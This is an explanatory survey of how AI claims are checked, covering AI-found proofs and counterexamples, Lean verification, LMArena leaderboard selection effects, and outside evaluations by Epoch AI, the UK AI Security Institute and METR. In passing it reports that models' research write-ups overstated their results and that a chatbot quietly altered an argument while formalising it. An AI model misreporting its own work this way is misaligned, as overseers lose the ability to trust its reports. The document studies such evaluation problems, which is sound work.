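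Lighthill's broadest conclusion, that AI was not a single field, looked plausible for many years. Then neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, became the best method for speech, images and translation. They were inspired by the study of the brain, Lighthill's category C, and had their greatest practical successes in category A. Neural networks therefore connected the two categories, though he was right that the robots of 1973 had not. Lighthill had seen potential value in neural network research, which most of Hinton's colleagues at Edinburgh considered a waste of time.

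Hinton largely agrees with the report. He thinks Lighthill was right that symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, could not work efficiently unless computers became millions of times faster. Hinton has a stake in this judgment because he spent his career on the rival approach. Faster computers did help, but researchers also needed a different way to represent knowledge. For example, a system that represents objects differing in 20 yes-or-no features needs about a million units (2²⁰) if it has one for every possible object, but only 20 if it has one for each feature. With one unit per feature, what the system learns about a feature can also apply to every object that has it.

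Lighthill could show from existing results that nobody had good grounds for promising human-level machines by 2000. But he could not use the combinatorial explosion to prove that the goal was out of reach, because such a proof would have to cover every possible method, including those nobody had yet invented. Sutherland made the same point in 1972, writing that there could be no guarantee of success and no proof that success was impossible.

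A funder cannot wait for such a proof, but it can reject inflated promises and still pay a few people to keep trying. Sutherland proposed five to seven years of generous support for any individual in Britain who could make a real contribution. In the 1980s Hinton joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Allen Newell was a leading figure. By Hinton's account, Newell did not believe in neural networks at all but thought a large AI centre should have one person working on them in case he was wrong.

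## Claims that AI solved open mathematical problems

Lighthill wrote in 1973 that the intelligence in a chess program came from the people behind it. A similar question of credit now arises when an AI model is said to have solved a mathematical problem, and people must also check whether the solution is correct and new. In October 2025 a vice president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claimed that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them. By the end of October 2026, models from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had disproved three well-known conjectures, and those announcements held up.

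### Ten problems listed as open

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 1,217 on the site, 652 of them unsolved. It says they have become an informal benchmark for AI in mathematics.

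Bloom marks a problem as open if he does not know of a paper that solves it. The label was often out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to look for more such papers. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they asked the model to find a published solution to every problem marked open, or else to report any partial progress worth adding to the site. They ran many queries in parallel and had GPT-5 filter the answers.

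The public wording grew stronger from post to post. The first post sounded modest, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, changed this to "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been "open for decades". He wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions", which can mean either locating solutions or working them out, but calling the problems "previously unsolved" meant that GPT-5 had worked them out. The problems could not have been on Bloom's list for decades, because the list was less than three years old.

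Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained what "open" meant on his site. (The Decoder misquoted this as "misinterpretation", which would have put the blame on readers.) Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, writes that 100,000 people viewed one of the OpenAI posts and that objections came within hours. Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying so, but Bloom's correction didn't depend on anyone's opinion of OpenAI or require access to GPT-5, because Bloom had written the label that Weil misread.

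Weil's sentence was an overclaim, whatever anyone intended. In *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) reports that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, deleted his own post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus did not believe him, and The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

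Some of the criticism was also wrong. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". GPT-5 had found other people's solutions, as the researchers had asked it to, and it was Weil who falsely claimed they were original.

The search itself was valuable. Mathematicians usually have to follow chains of references or guess the phrase an earlier author used. GPT-5 could start from the statement of the problem and could also find results in a neighbouring field with different terminology. Bloom called this ability "already useful and impressive enough", and the mathematician Terence Tao considered such time-saving work the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

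### The first new solutions

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price soon made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333 and wrote that, as far as they knew, no human had solved it before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

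By 4 January 2026 he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Nobody could find an earlier proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and solved with known methods. The claim that AI had solved an open problem was true, though the result was far less than Weil had announced.

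A Google DeepMind team worked through 700 problems marked open on Bloom's site. In January the team reported that it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Counting all 13 as new would have repeated Weil's mistake on a similar scale. In May another DeepMind team reported that an AI agent had solved nine of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each.

### The unit distance disproof

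On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. With a suitably scaled square grid he obtained slightly more than n pairs, or about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed. An internal OpenAI model proved them wrong by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number greater than zero.

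The construction generalises Erdős's grid. If the points are complex numbers, adding a number of absolute value 1 moves a point by one unit. A set has many unit distances if many such shifts move its points onto other points in the set. The grid uses complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are whole numbers. The model replaced them with a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which the number of suitable shifts grows fast enough to keep the exponent above 1.

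Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version with their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The nine included Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier, and Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory and had received the proof from Sellke and another OpenAI researcher. Litt writes that he quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct.

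OpenAI chose which mathematicians to ask, and one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia for a job at the company. Both facts matter much less for a published proof, which any specialist can read, than for a safety claim based on private tests, where they would be serious. The mathematicians' version is a few pages long, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought people would have been less willing to check a longer one.

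In their version, ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny, but any fixed ε above zero contradicts the conjecture. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin, also one of the nine, soon raised ε to about 0.014. The best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, so nobody yet knows the true exponent.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". He at first misheard the news on a call and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, which he thought would have required a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. According to Bloom, the disproof showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such problems than people had suspected, but it did not supply the new geometric tools that a proof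 would probably have needed.

### How to check the Jacobian counterexample

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map combines the rates at which each output changes with each input. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map sends all points close enough to it to different outputs. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must be reversible, so no two points share an output, however far apart they are.

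A counterexample needs only a constant nonzero determinant and two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao gives the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. With x, y and z as inputs, its three outputs are:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The shared output takes a minute to confirm. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

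F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to the same output, so nobody can work backwards from that output to a single input. It also sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to that output.

The determinant takes longer, but it is easy where x = 0. The rates of change there are:

| | as x changes | as y changes | as z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
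| F₁ | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| F₂ | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| F₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has only one nonzero entry, so the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2, whatever y and z are. For other values of x there are many more terms, but they cancel to leave −2 again. A few lines of computer algebra code, such as those in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*, can confirm this.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to vanish at once, and Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. He also explained why the three points have the same output. A cubic polynomial that is the product of three different linear factors can be written in three ways as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, and each way corresponds to a different input. The counterexample settles the question in three or more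 dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

Anyone who knows undergraduate mathematics could check this claim without having access to Fable or trusting Anthropic, which makes it easier to check than most claims about AI.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The third conjecture was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of them is in its named position. The solver must find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the hypothesis states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

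On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes this. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, the running time is

2^(C · n · g(n)), where g(n) = log log n / √(log n)

and C is a constant. As n grows, g(n) falls towards zero, so C · g(n) eventually drops below any fixed c. It falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, g(n) is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, far more switches than any computer could store.

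The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the version with the best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The result matters for theory because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, calls it an important step towards solving P versus NP, the most famous question in the field. Fortnow's account gives little support to that description, since he points out that the algorithm brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman and is not close to what a comparable speed-up for all such problems would require.

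OpenAI also changed how it released the proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For this result it approached Ryan Williams of MIT, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refuted. 许 reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

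The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a proof checker. Anthropic soon released its own proof, and by 28 October two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler ones.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, but a user can still add an axiom or insert the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step. Lean records both, so a reader can check for them. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch thinks the main risk is a formal theorem that differs from the intended one, rather than bugs in Lean.

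The recent proofs left different amounts of work to people.

| Result | Formal check | What people had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 397 | An AI tool translated the proof into Lean | Whether it was new (it was not) |
| Unit distance disproof | 14,831 lines of Lean, with two older theorems assumed | Whether the older theorems were stated correctly |
| Jacobian counterexample | Lean and a second checker, Isabelle | Whether the formal map was the announced one |
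| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean, for a slightly slower algorithm | Whether the slower algorithm still refutes the hypothesis (it does) |

*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that, for the unit distance check, its researchers compared both assumed theorems with the original sources by hand. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider read the Lean statement and confirmed that it expressed the intended result, with a weaker but sufficient bound.

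A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to formalize. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write that argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the formal proof, which was sound, even though the written proof was still wrong.

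Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution, announced in September 2026, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the written proof needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls in the result, while the Lean version needs five. The researchers do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Their warning is for people who want to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its intermediate results.

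The lack of a Lean proof isn't evidence of an error. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out of an earlier write-up, but formally proving that a simple computer can carry it out quickly enough is very laborious.

No proof checker would have caught Weil's mistake. If OpenAI had translated the ten published solutions into Lean, Lean would have accepted every correct one, because it does not check whether a theorem has already been proved. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Problem 397, for example, but the problem had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. To catch such errors, people have to search the literature, a task GPT-5 had just done well.

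### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI listed itself as the only author on the unit distance paper. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation using Codex, another OpenAI tool. Gowers calls this the first famous problem that AI solved without human intervention after being given the question. Bloom agrees that the original proof was valid but stresses that people improved it significantly.

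Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. If a human author had left them out, she wrote, readers would assume that the author had not known about them. That excuse doesn't work for a model trained on so much of the literature. She also believed that a group of experts as well qualified as the nine could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if they had been given a reason to look for one. Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and failed, which suggests that finding one may not have been easy.

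Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge's announcement of the counterexample credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Fable with work leading to the counterexample. Anyone can check the counterexample, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much guidance Fable received.

Credit for Navier–Stokes was less clear. Fortnow reports in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted a statement hours before OpenAI's announcement. The statement described the progress he and Alpöge had made, the earlier research programme they had built on, and his dealings with OpenAI. Fortnow wrote the next day that he was still trying to understand what had happened. Both sides had Lean proofs, but these could not establish who had contributed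 what.

Wood also warned in May that published successes do not show how often AI has offered a wrong proof. In its largest release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. This figure gives part of the missing context, but it does not show how many of the failed attempts looked convincing. Such attempts were Wood's main worry, because she thought it would often be easier for an AI model to persuade people that it had a proof than to find a correct one.

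## Benchmark scores and outside tests of AI models

Benchmark scores are harder to check than the Jacobian counterexample, which a reader can confirm with pencil and paper. A score depends on which version of a model the testers used, how they ran it and which results they chose to publish. In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a popular public leaderboard, but the score belonged to a version that Meta had not released. In 2026 several outside groups tested the leading models themselves. Some results were less favorable than the developers' own reports, while others showed abilities growing faster than the testers had forecast.

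### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The leaderboard started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now uses the name Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes from these "battles" into scores. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

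Here A and B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%.

In its launch announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which put that version in second place. But The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that people who tried Maverick elsewhere found it much less impressive, even with the instructions Meta recommended.

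LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the battles. The experimental version had given long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please human voters. LMArena then tested the version that anyone could download, which was in 32nd place by 12 April.

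Meta's sentence was literally true and included the word "experimental", but a reader would naturally take a score in a product announcement to describe the product. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, and said that services offering Llama 4 needed a few days to set it up properly. Setup problems may explain some of the complaints, but not why Meta had entered a different version. A developer can also do well on LMArena without having any test questions in advance, by training a model to write the kind of answer voters like.

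The low rank doesn't prove that the released Maverick was a bad model. The Decoder noted that the gaps between scores were often marginal, and that some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. LMArena's "style control" setting adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. The experimental version fell only from second to fifth under this setting, so either the two versions differed in more than length and formatting, or the adjustment removed only part of their effect.

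### The best of 27

Meta had tested many other versions in private. LMArena let developers enter unreleased variants under anonymous labels, see their scores and withdraw them without publishing anything. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. In a smaller sample collected from the site between January and March 2025, they found 27 unnamed variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

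This gives a developer an advantage even if all its variants are equally good. Every score contains some random error, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose 27 variants have the same true score, and the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 10 points. Each variant has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 19.6 points above its true level. The chance that all 27 do is

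0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.50

so about half the time, the best variant scores at least 19.6 points too high. On average its score is about 20 points too high. If the developer publishes only that score, readers see a 20-point improvement that does not exist.

The expected excess is proportional to the standard error but grows slowly with the number of variants.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess with a standard error of 10 | With a standard error of 5 |
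|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on LMArena without disclosing that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, or about two standard errors, so a standard error of 10 points is realistic. The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

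Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta had gained. Meta had customised the version of Maverick that got the high score, which was probably a bigger problem than luck.

### LMArena's reply and its new rules

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary chance. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only its highest score benefits from this kind of chance.

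LMArena had a better objection to the paper's simulation of private testing. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much spread the researchers assumed in the variants' scores. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another, which would require spreads of about 27 and 65 points respectively. The note adds that the researchers mixed random error with real differences between variants. A developer does not mislead anyone by using the leaderboard to find a truly better variant and then releasing it.

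In LMArena's own simulation, random error had an effect of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The last row of the table would match this figure if the standard error were 5 points instead of 10. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many votes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many votes a variant collects before the developer chooses.

Both sides had a stake in the argument. Singh and many of her colleagues worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that one of those models appeared in unusually few battles. LMArena was defending its main product. Willison, who was not involved, complained that LMArena's first posts on X left out the most interesting point, that developers could pick their best result, though its longer reply did address it.

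Some of the other corrections in that reply are less convincing. LMArena said the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. But the paper counts two kinds of open model separately, at 8.9% and 29.7% of the data, which add up to 38.6%. LMArena had a stronger objection to the claim that developers could improve performance by up to 112% by training on its data. Singh and colleagues had measured this on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts whose answers are judged by an AI model, so the number may not apply to live voting. NeurIPS later accepted the paper. The revised abstract no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, but it keeps the 112% figure and specifies that it refers to ArenaHard.

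LMArena changed several rules in 2025. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wanted a score before releasing a model had to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions were identical. If they differed, Arena would remove the model until it could test the public version. This rule would have applied to Maverick.

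Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. These new votes help correct a score that was high by chance, because the same luck does not carry over to them. If a variant scored 20 points too high in private, an equal number of new votes should cut the excess to about 10, even if Arena keeps counting the old ones.

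Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing every private score and limiting developers to perhaps three variants at a time. It has done neither, so outsiders still can't learn how many variants a developer tested to get its best result.

### Epoch AI's test of original research

Developers increasingly claim that their models can help with AI research itself. Epoch AI tested a demanding version of this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a method of training AI, and compared their results with a recent method that people had invented and the models had not seen. The comparison can be written as

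share of human gain = (model's method − starting point) / (human method − starting point)

If, for example, ordinary training scores 40 on a test and the human method scores 60, a model whose method scores 43 has achieved 15% of the human gain. In Epoch's test, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars of experiments.

The models' write-ups also overstated the results of the research, which is a good reason for outside testers to measure the outcome directly instead of relying on the write-ups.

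Epoch's test is also limited because it compared the models with a human method already known to work. The method's inventors may have tried other ideas that failed, and a group of skilled researchers with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The test therefore shows that the models did not match a known success, but not how they compare with a typical researcher. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was already in their training data, which makes a test like this much less useful.

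CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton University, gives AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) research questions whose answers nobody has published, and asks the original researchers to grade the papers the agents write. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the graders rejected the papers. The CRUX team had recorded its predictions beforehand, so it could not quietly change them afterwards.

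OpenAI had not claimed that Sol could replace its researchers, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did say that Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. That is compatible with Epoch's finding, because a model can be good at running known training methods without being able to invent a better one.

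A high benchmark ranking is also a poor guide to how well a model does ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### The UK institute's simulated network

The second test confirmed a developer's warning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. It tests the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built by experts. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range with 32 steps. It reached the end in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

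On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the simulated company network in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. What these results mean for a real network depends partly on the test conditions.

| Condition | How it affects the result |
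|---|---|
| AISI had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in | Makes success more impressive than on the earlier range |
| No human helped the models | Supports the claim that they can act alone |
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Measures the models' ability, not what an ordinary user could make them do |
| No active defenders | Security staff at a real company might have noticed and intervened |
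| A setup error gave the models extra starting access | Made the task easier by an unknown amount |

AISI had acknowledged that its earlier ranges also lacked defenders, as well as defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. The setup error is a more serious problem. If all three models had the same access, the error probably does not explain the difference between Sol and the two newer models, but a repeat without it would be stronger evidence.

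AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The range is close to the second criterion, but as a single simulated network it cannot establish the first, which refers to many real systems.

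Before the release, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. AISI's test supported the more serious reading of the company's preliminary evidence, which shows that outside evaluation can support a higher estimate than the developer's as well as a lower one.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a large improvement on tests that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on "Easy" challenges, and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the labels were a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for that model. Even so, Astra's failure on the Elite challenges is a reason not to treat AISI's perfect score as proof that the model can break into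 anything.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may take much less time, or more.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, and then have the model attempt the tasks. Finally, they fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A simple way to write such a curve is

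P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h the time horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For an invented model with a horizon of one hour and b = 1, it is 80% for a 15-minute task and 20% for a four-hour task. A horizon of one hour thus does not mean that someone can rely on the model for an hour's work.

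*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with around every seven months in METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

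METR also reported that capability was getting harder to measure. Long tasks are expensive to create and to time. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a strong model's measured time horizon. In June, METR (2026) warned that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it chose to handle the results.

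The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in these times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all horizons by the same factor does not affect the ratios between them. The analysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they were and could make the growth rate wrong as well.

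Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, early growth in the time horizon overstated how fast models were improving, but this does not account for the recent growth, which involves much longer tasks.

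Tasks with checkable answers also leave out a lot of research work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said much more work was needed.

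### OpenAI's figures for its own agents

Two days before METR's report, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how much its researchers used AI agents, how they spent their time and what the research produced. Developers can measure how models perform in everyday work, which outsiders rarely see.

In October, AI agents completed an estimated 46% of the staff-assigned research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

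These figures look far below METR's. Under the simple curve above with b = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The gap is most likely due to differences in the tasks. METR's are self-contained and have clear answers, whereas a colleague's request may depend on a large body of existing code or on goals that nobody has written down. Probably, METR's number is a better guide to how fast models are improving, and OpenAI's figures are better for estimating how often they finish a real job.

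OpenAI's measurement also has a selection problem, because its staff chose which tasks to give to agents. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even without better agents. The rate would understate the agents' improvement if staff gave them more ambitious tasks as they got better. Outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger without seeing the tasks. Testing old and new agents on the same set of tasks would separate the two effects.

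OpenAI benefits from looking advanced, so the weak result for coding is more credible than a flattering one. OpenAI also reported in September that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, a figure that is easy to misread. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts how long the agents ran. An agent that works for eight hours and fails counts as much as one that succeeds, so the figure does not mean that research became three times as fast.

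METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Newsroom America simplified this by attributing the entire doubling in speed to AI.

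METR's staff had seen much more than an ordinary outsider could. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is stronger than a company's own claim, but other researchers cannot yet repeat it.

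### When a test underestimates a model

Testers can also underestimate a model, because a capable model can fail if the software that connects it to the test, often called a harness, is poor. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how much of its earlier work it can access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, depended on how the test was run. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too, so Sol had to keep relearning what it had already worked out. MINT Research reports that when testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced only a sixth as much text.

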